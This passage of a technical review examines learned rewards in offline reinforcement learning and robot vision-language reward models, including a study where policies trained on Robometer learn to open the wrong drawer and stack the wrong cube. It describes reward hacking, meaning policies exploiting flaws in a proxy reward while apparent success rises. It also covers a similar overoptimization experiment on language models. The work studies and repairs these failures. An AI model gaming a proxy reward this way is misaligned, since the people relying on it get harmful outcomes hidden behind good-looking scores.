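| halfcheetah-expert | 0.0% | 467.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | −285.8 |
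| hopper-medium-expert | 1.2% | 623.0 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 18.3 |

Shin and colleagues kept the first four tasks and a kitchen task for testing learned rewards. In the maze recordings, a ball travels between random points, so imitating them doesn't take it to any particular goal. Flow-merge is a traffic simulation. The kitchen task has a reported loss of 25%, but it is a doubtful choice because the losses reported for the kitchen tasks don't match those calculated from the printed scores.

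A loss near zero doesn't always mean that the data make the reward unnecessary, because an algorithm that fails to learn can also be insensitive to the reward. On halfcheetah-expert, the agent earned only 468 with the true reward, about a ninth of what it earned from the much worse medium recordings, so the algorithm was evidently failing to learn from the expert data.

Shin and colleagues then learned rewards from scripted preference labels and rescaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100. On halfcheetah-expert, the best learned reward scored 176, but the constant average reward also scored about 106, and the agent trained on the true reward performed poorly. On maze2d-medium, the best learned reward scored 86. This is much better evidence of a good reward than the 176, because both constant rewards did worse than the random policy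 on that dataset.

### A learned reward that beats the true one

The same caution applies to STAR, which limits the reward gaps between labelled clips and keeps the policy near well-supported actions. On hopper-medium-expert, Bai and colleagues report a score of 96.75 for STAR with human preferences and 73.55 for IQL with the true reward. STAR's higher score is weak evidence that its learned reward is at least as good as the true one, because ATAC scored 106.4 on this dataset with no reward information.

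The difference in algorithms may explain the gap. STAR builds on TD3, and TD3+BC with the true reward scored 101.17 in the same comparison, more than STAR. The order of the two true-reward baselines reverses on antmaze-medium-play, a maze task with a four-legged robot, where IQL scored 73.88 and TD3+BC scored 0.25. Differences between algorithms can therefore be larger than the difference STAR shows on Hopper.

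Chance is another possibility. IQL's score of 73.55 on hopper-medium-expert has a standard deviation of 41.47, so some evaluations probably ended in early falls. Li and colleagues' IQL agents stayed upright for an average of 980 steps with the true reward on this dataset, which suggests that IQL can score considerably higher with other settings. Bai and colleagues indicate that they trained only STAR and one baseline themselves, so the other scores may come from experiments with different settings.

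STAR's reward may still be good. The paper's ablation and its direct comparison with the true reward are better evidence of the reward's quality than the D4RL results, because both come from online tasks, where the agent isn't imitating good recordings.

### Offline preference methods in 2026

OPRIDE, by Yang and colleagues, explicitly addresses overoptimization by lowering the discount factor where value networks disagree. It does this for the $m$% of steps in each training batch where the networks disagree most, so the same share of steps is affected whether the networks nearly agree everywhere or disagree badly everywhere.

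OPRIDE finishes by running IQL on the relabelled recordings. IQL imitates the recorded behaviour when the reward contains no information, so part of OPRIDE's average score of 83 on seven Meta-World tasks could come from imitation. Imitation less easily explains the gain from 58 to 83 that came from choosing more informative comparisons, since the recordings and the final algorithm stayed the same.

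Another group tries to avoid fitting a separate reward network. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, present FB-PbRL, which works in four steps:

1. From unlabelled recordings, it trains two networks, $F$ and $B$. The product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$ predicts how often an agent that starts with $(s,a)$ will later visit $(s',a')$, with later visits discounted. The vector $z$ represents the task.
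2. It trains one policy that takes $z$ as an input and can therefore perform many tasks.
3. It uses the preference labels to find the $z$ that best explains them.
4. It fine-tunes the networks and $z$ together on the labels.

The third step is easier than training a reward network. With $B$ fixed, the preference loss is convex in $z$, which typically has a few hundred entries. Each $z$ still defines an implicit reward, which is a weighted sum of $B$'s outputs. But the labels only have to determine the weights, and the features come from a model of how the robot moves. This restriction acts as a regulariser, at least until fine-tuning changes the features too.

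To show why they avoid a separate reward network, they fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward on two simulated walking-robot tasks, Walker-run and Walker-flip, and used it to choose $z$. Over five runs, the resulting policies had much lower true returns than policies whose $z$ was chosen using the true reward. The learned rewards clustered in the middle of their range and tracked the true ones poorly.

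The paper calls this over-optimization, but a reward that was inaccurate from the start would give the same result, since the test doesn't track proxy and true return during training. The test does show that the reward matters on these two tasks. The paper also reports that FB-PbRL consistently beat earlier offline preference methods on locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks, and remained competitive with far fewer labels.

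### When conservatism stops helping

The reward matters more when the data are broader. With the true reward, ATAC scored higher on hopper-medium-replay than on hopper-medium (101.5 against 84.8), because it had more varied behaviour to combine. With wrong rewards, it scored only 48 to 77 on hopper-medium-replay, against 92 to 94 on hopper-medium. A policy can stay within varied data in many ways, and a wrong reward can lead it to a bad one. A designer who is unsure of the learned reward may therefore prefer a narrower dataset of decent behaviour, even though it lowers the best achievable score.

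A conservative algorithm can't produce good behaviour if the recordings contain little of it. On hopper-random, for example, none of ATAC's agents scored above 31. The bias in the data can also favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose an operator stops each recording as soon as a robot has placed a cup on a shelf, without marking this as a success. The successful recordings are then the short ones, and a pessimistic agent may learn to keep holding the cup. Li and colleagues warn that with this kind of bias, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

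In practice, conservative offline algorithms also stay within the data only approximately. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets for simulated robots that have to avoid hazards, then trained ATAC on the rest. The trained agents met the benchmark's safety limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. On the four tasks that involve driving in circles, they reached about three to six times that limit.

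Conservatism can also weaken when an offline agent continues to train online. Once a simulated cheetah has tried sliding on its back and the attempt is in the training data, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC discourage sliding less strongly. Unless someone updates the reward network, it will still give sliding a high score.

A small experiment on language models suggests that strong offline conservatism might make later online training worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) first trained a model with direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy to preferences without a separate reward model and uses a weight $\beta$ to keep the policy near a reference. They then trained the model online against three learned reward models, with accuracy on school mathematics problems as the true reward. After rescaling, the cumulative excess of proxy over true reward was 31.1 at $\beta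 = 0.31$, 43.0 at $\beta = 1$ and 145.8 at $\beta = 2.38$.

This evidence is weak because it comes from three settings with no reported repeats, and the measure counts only the moments when the proxy was ahead, although the true reward was ahead most of the time. The online penalty also grew with $\beta$, so the offline phase wasn't the only difference. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high $\beta$ makes the policy less varied, but the policies started online training with almost the same entropy, and the derivative in their proof implies that entropy rises with $\beta$. Robots may behave differently, so someone would have to repeat the experiment in continuous control.

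### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a learned reward includes control runs, which train the same algorithm on the same recordings with true, zero, random and negated rewards, and treat recorded falls and successes the same way every time. These runs show how much the score depends on the reward. Suppose a learned reward scored 50 with CQL on halfcheetah-medium. That is 87% of the true-reward score of 57.2, but the random reward already gets 43.5, so the learned reward has achieved only 47% of the improvement from random to true reward. On hopper-medium, ATAC scores higher with zero reward than with the true reward, so there is no such improvement to measure a learned reward against.

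The recordings should also allow clearly different behaviours, preferably including some that nobody demonstrated. Shin and colleagues built several tasks like this. In one, a ball had to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although the recordings showed only trips between random points. In another, they recorded a cart with a hinged pole under random control and used preferences to teach three behaviours. The trained agent did better than imitation alone would allow, balancing the pole for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings, and spinning it anticlockwise for 190, compared with 72.

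Every offline agent already trains on a frozen reward, so a relearning test has to change how the agent is trained. In a simulator, researchers can train a new agent online with SAC on the same frozen reward, without any conservative term, and plot its proxy and true returns. If the proxy return rises while the true return falls, the reward contains an exploit that the offline agent had not reached because its training was limited to recorded data.

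## Visual reward models for robot arms: the drawer and stacking experiments

Robometer and RoboReward, both released in 2026, are downloadable, general-purpose reward models that score camera images of a robot against a written instruction such as "open the middle drawer". Their developers intend them for tasks, rooms and robots absent from the training data. The reward model stays frozen and nobody collects labels for the new task, so any mistakes it makes there go uncorrected while the policy trains on them.

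### Scoring a video against an instruction

Both models start from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text as input). Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, fine-tuned it to score a whole attempt from 1 (no useful change) to 5 (every requirement met). Public robot recordings mostly show successes, so they created failures by using language models to write new instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all, and by cutting videos short to show unfinished attempts. Without these examples, the 4-billion-parameter model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. The 8-billion-parameter model had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models tested.

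On a real arm, reinforcement learning with RoboReward's scores as the reward raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, success reached 75% and 90% on the same tasks, respectively. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of policies trained on it. They concluded that held-out accuracy predicts well how a reward model will perform in training.

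The model in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) is designed to score an attempt at every moment. It takes eight frames spread over the attempt so far and estimates both progress, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is done. The progress labels need no human judgement, because frame $t$ of a successful $T$-frame recording gets the label $t/T$. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also takes progress labels from video timelines.

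Failed recordings have no such timeline. Robometer therefore has a third output, which compares two videos and is trained to prefer the successful one. The training data also include videos played partly backwards and videos paired with another task's instruction, for which the progress target is zero. Robometer was trained on over a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot.

### Robometer's tests of RoboReward

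Liang and colleagues compared reward models on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They measured how well each model ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64, the smaller RoboReward model 0.50, and the larger one 0.47.

Liang and colleagues then used Robometer and the smaller RoboReward model to train a real arm whose starting policy succeeded 20% of the time. Robometer raised success to 85% and RoboReward to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. They attribute the gap on the first task to RoboReward often giving its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

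Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the first gap, 17 successes against 11, could be chance (Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.08). The two-stage gap, 14 against 4, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Liang and colleagues also paired videos with the instructions for other tasks, and Robometer separated matching from mismatched pairs better than the other models. But telling a drawer task from a cup task is easier than telling two drawers apart when both need the same pulling movement.

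### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues tested the harder case in *CriticHack*, an October 2026 preprint. A simulated arm must pull a cabinet's middle drawer open by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open, and they count a wrong-object failure if the arm fails the task and pulls that drawer more than 20 mm further. They read these outcomes from the simulator's joint positions, which the reward model never receives.

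The starting policy, a diffusion policy cloned from demonstrations, succeeds in 17.2% of attempts. PPO then trains all 252 million parameters of its denoising network for 40 iterations of 126 attempts each. The only reward is Robometer's success probability at the last frame. In the control runs, the reward is how far the middle drawer actually opened. Luo and colleagues ran five training runs with each of these two rewards and three with each of the others in the table, and tested every final policy on the same 512 random seeds. The table gives changes in percentage points.

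| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | All attempts that opened the upper drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True drawer opening (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Wrong-object failures began at 14.1%. They rose more in every Robometer run than in any control run, and this remained true when Luo and colleagues added three more runs per reward. Only the reward differed, so this is strong evidence that it caused the difference. The success figure also overstates Robometer's performance, because in about half of the extra successes across all eight runs, the arm also pulled open the upper drawer.

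The published recipe in the third row penalises the policy at every step and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of runs, Luo and colleagues found that the probability crossed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also crossed about 60 steps earlier on average in the failures, so opening the wrong drawer ended the penalties sooner. Robometer's success detector therefore has the same kind of fault that Liang and colleagues reported in RoboReward.

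Whether this is overoptimization depends on the true reward. If only the success rate matters, the true reward rose. But if each wrong-object failure cancels out the value of $c$ successes, the true reward changed by $10.2 - 10.9c$ points, which is negative once $c$ exceeds 0.94. For a robot that fetches medicines, opening the wrong drawer could easily do that much harm.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical arm, without further training, in a copy of the simulated scene. Over 120 trials per condition, the wrong-object failure rate was 8.3% with the starting policy, 10.0% with the control policies and 24.2% with the Robometer policies. The 95% interval for the difference between the Robometer and control policies is about 4 to 25 percentage points. The Robometer policies succeeded in 17.5% of trials and the control policies in 20.0%, a difference that chance could easily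 explain.

### An accuracy score that hid the problem

A designer would normally check that the reward model separates successes from failures and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539 between successes and wrong-object failures, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

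The overall figure is a weighted average. Let $n_{\text{wrong}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ be the numbers of wrong-object and other failures, and let $A_{\text{wrong}}$ and $A_{\text{other}}$ be the AUROC of successes against each kind. The overall AUROC is then

$$A = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}}\,A_{\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{other}}\,A_{\text{other}}}{n_{\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{other}}}$$

The 72 wrong-object failures had a weight of only 0.17 in the overall AUROC because there were 352 other failures. Most of the others made little progress and were easy to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.539 for the wrong-object failures. The overall AUROC was therefore $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success.

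This weakens Lee and colleagues' case for held-out accuracy. Their correlation is between accuracy and the success of the trained policies, and success rose in the drawer experiment too. It doesn't cover what happens in failed attempts.

Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer uses the name of the drawer by scoring the same recordings under other instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for attempts that opened the top drawer. Robometer evidently recognises drawer opening but not which drawer the instruction means. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, with averages of 4.91 and 4.83 out of 5. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples where the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

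### The same instruction in other words

A reward model's score can also change when an instruction is reworded without changing the task. For *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (September 2026), Jeung, Yoon and colleagues collected 21,673 paraphrased instructions for 2,390 recordings of real robots. They counted a crossing when a model gave the same recording a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another.

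Some paraphrases described the finished state instead of the action, or the reverse. On these paraphrases, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite crossed on 61% of recordings and Llama 4 Scout on 56%. The two RoboReward models crossed on 9% and 11%, and they crossed on fewer when the paraphrases were simpler. Larger models and models that reason before answering weren't reliably more stable.

The crossing rate is a strict measure, because each recording has about nine wordings and a single odd score is enough to count it as a crossing. Only 4–5% of individual paraphrases reversed RoboReward's result for the original instruction. RoboReward may also have had an advantage, because the recordings come from the test set that Lee and colleagues built alongside it. Jeung and colleagues didn't include Robometer in their main comparison.

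A reward model can give stable scores under paraphrase without capturing what the instruction means. A model whose scores didn't depend on the word "middle" could be stable and still reward the wrong drawer. RoboReward did well on the paraphrase test despite its mistakes with drawers. Averaging the scores over several wordings could reduce the effect of an odd phrase, but it wouldn't help with a distinction that the model fails to make under any wording.

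### Why both outcomes rise

The closed form for KL-penalised training, in which the best policy reweights the reference policy's behaviour by $e^{r/\beta}$, explains how success and wrong-object failures can rise together. If $p_0(c)$ is the share of some outcome $c$ before training, its share afterwards is

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

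where both averages are over the starting policy's attempts. When the penalty is heavy, $r/\beta$ is small and $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$. This gives

$$\frac{p_\beta(c)}{p_0(c)} \approx 1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r\mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta}$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. On the drawer task, Robometer gave average rewards of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to wrong-object failures and 0.32 across all attempts. Both outcomes scored far above the overall average, so both should become more common, even though successes scored slightly higher.

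The same reward model could be harmless with a better starting policy. Suppose 90% of attempts succeed, 5% are wrong-object failures and 5% are other failures, with the same average scores as before. The overall average is then about 0.62, so wrong-object failures score just below it and should become slightly rarer.

When the penalty is light, the highest-scoring attempts dominate both averages. In a second drawer study, whose starting policy had already been trained on learned rewards, 13 of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures. Strong enough optimisation therefore lowers the success rate by replacing successes with these failures.

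*CriticHack* shows this in a restricted experiment that froze the diffusion policy and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise sequences to feed it. In all five drawer runs with Robometer as the reward, wrong-object failures rose and successes fell, though in one run only from 4 to 3. In the two runs with 64 test attempts each, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while the Robometer score more than doubled. This is overoptimization even if the true reward counts only successes.

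Across 26 settings of the restricted experiment, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. The formula is less exact when training updates the whole network. For the main drawer task, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points, but the measured rise over all eight runs was 10.2. Reweighting can only change how often the policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training can also produce new ones.

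### Stacking predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues could make predictions in advance for a second task, in which the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy mostly goes by position, so if the cubes are swapped, it usually picks up the other one. Each wrong stack therefore tends to replace a correct one, so the rule has to compare the scores of those two outcomes with each other, not with the average over all attempts.

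Robometer scored stacks made with the cube from the second position higher, whichever cube was there. Wrong stacks should therefore become more common when the decoy is in that position and disappear when the target is. A third arrangement mixed attempts using a near-red decoy with attempts using a blue one. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the target well enough to score stacks from the target's position higher overall.

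| Arrangement | Mean score, wrong stack | Mean score, correct stack | Mean score, all attempts | Prediction | Wrong stacks before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | No rise | 18% → 0% |

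All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on true success instead of Robometer's scores eliminated the wrong stacks, so the rise in wrong stacks came from the scores. In the other two arrangements, training on Robometer's scores raised success to 88% and 84%.

The predictions depended on knowing which alternatives to compare a wrong stack with. Wrong stacks scored above the average over all attempts in all three arrangements, so the drawer version of the rule would have predicted a rise in each and been wrong in two. Luo and colleagues made their predictions before training, based on how the starting policy chose its cube. Someone with a new task would have to do a similar analysis before trusting the rule.

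They turn the rule into a check that a designer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation seeds.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check took 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label the videos by hand, while one training run took 5,040. It predicted the result correctly in all nine studies of full-network training, although Luo and colleagues made two of those predictions after training. The check can only find failures that somebody has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. The evidence covers only two simulated tasks, one of which Luo and colleagues repeated on a physical arm.

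### Putting the other objects back

A repair based on this check removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program restores the state behind each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the arm opened the upper drawer when the instruction didn't name it, the new frames show that drawer as it was at the start, so the attempt looks as if it achieved nothing.

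On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Three training runs on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as the control. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking arrangement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way had 10.8% wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies.

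Luo and colleagues also rendered the frames again without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures still rose, so the reset made the difference. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. It failed on the drawer task because the arm had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, and training with this rule cut successes to 25.

The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit its state, so it can't supply rewards for training on a physical robot. Someone must also tell the program which object the instruction names, a distinction Robometer fails to make. The extra computation is rendering eight more frames per attempt.

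The method also assumes that unnamed objects don't matter. If the robot has to move a cup to reach a box, resetting the cup in the picture could hide a necessary step or make the cup overlap the box. Because the pictures erase what happened to the other objects, nothing penalises the robot for disturbing them. The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer still rose by 4.7 points, about as much as in the control.

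When simulator labels are available, a designer can train a task-specific success classifier instead. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled attempts and used it as the reward in the second drawer study. Success rose by about 16 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase.

### Equal distances from the starting policy

A KL penalty would not have singled out the harmful policies, because they had not moved consistently further from the starting policy than the harmless ones. On the main drawer task, the harmful policies, which were trained on Robometer, ended at an average KL divergence of 2.46 nats per decision from the starting policy, and the harmless control policies ended at 2.33, with overlapping ranges. In the second drawer study, the Robometer policies ended at 2.15 and the harmless policies, trained on the success classifier, ended at 2.45.

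Stopping earlier would not have separated the two outcomes either. The table follows the Robometer runs in the second study.

| Iteration | KL per decision (nats) | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Stopping at iteration 20 would have roughly halved the rise in wrong-object failures but given up almost two thirds of the gain in success. If a KL penalty mostly acts like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found with language models, it would involve a similar trade-off.

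The outcome rates show why distance from the starting policy is a poor guide here. Raising wrong-object failures from 14.1% to 25.0% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.04 nats over a whole attempt, and raising success from 17.2% to 27.4% requires about 0.03. A penalty heavy enough to prevent the harmful change would prevent the useful one as well. Chi-squared divergence doesn't help much either, since the corresponding minimums are about 0.10 and 0.07. The failure was not rare to begin with, as the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven.

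A KL penalty still limits the total damage. In the closed-form solution, a heavy enough penalty keeps training in the range where success and wrong-object failures both rise, before the highest-scoring failures predominate. The penalty also preserves skills that the reward leaves out, as in Chen and colleagues' block-pushing task, and discourages exploits that the starting policy rarely or never produces.

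The main drawer runs don't directly test such a penalty, because they limit the size of each update but don't penalise moving away from the starting policy. The restricted runs trained with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, did include this penalty, with a weight of 0.04. Success still fell in both GRPO drawer runs that used Robometer's reward. GRPO rescales rewards within small groups of attempts, so this weight isn't directly comparable with $\beta$ in the formula. A heavier penalty might have preserved the success rate, but the rule predicts that wrong-object failures would still have risen.
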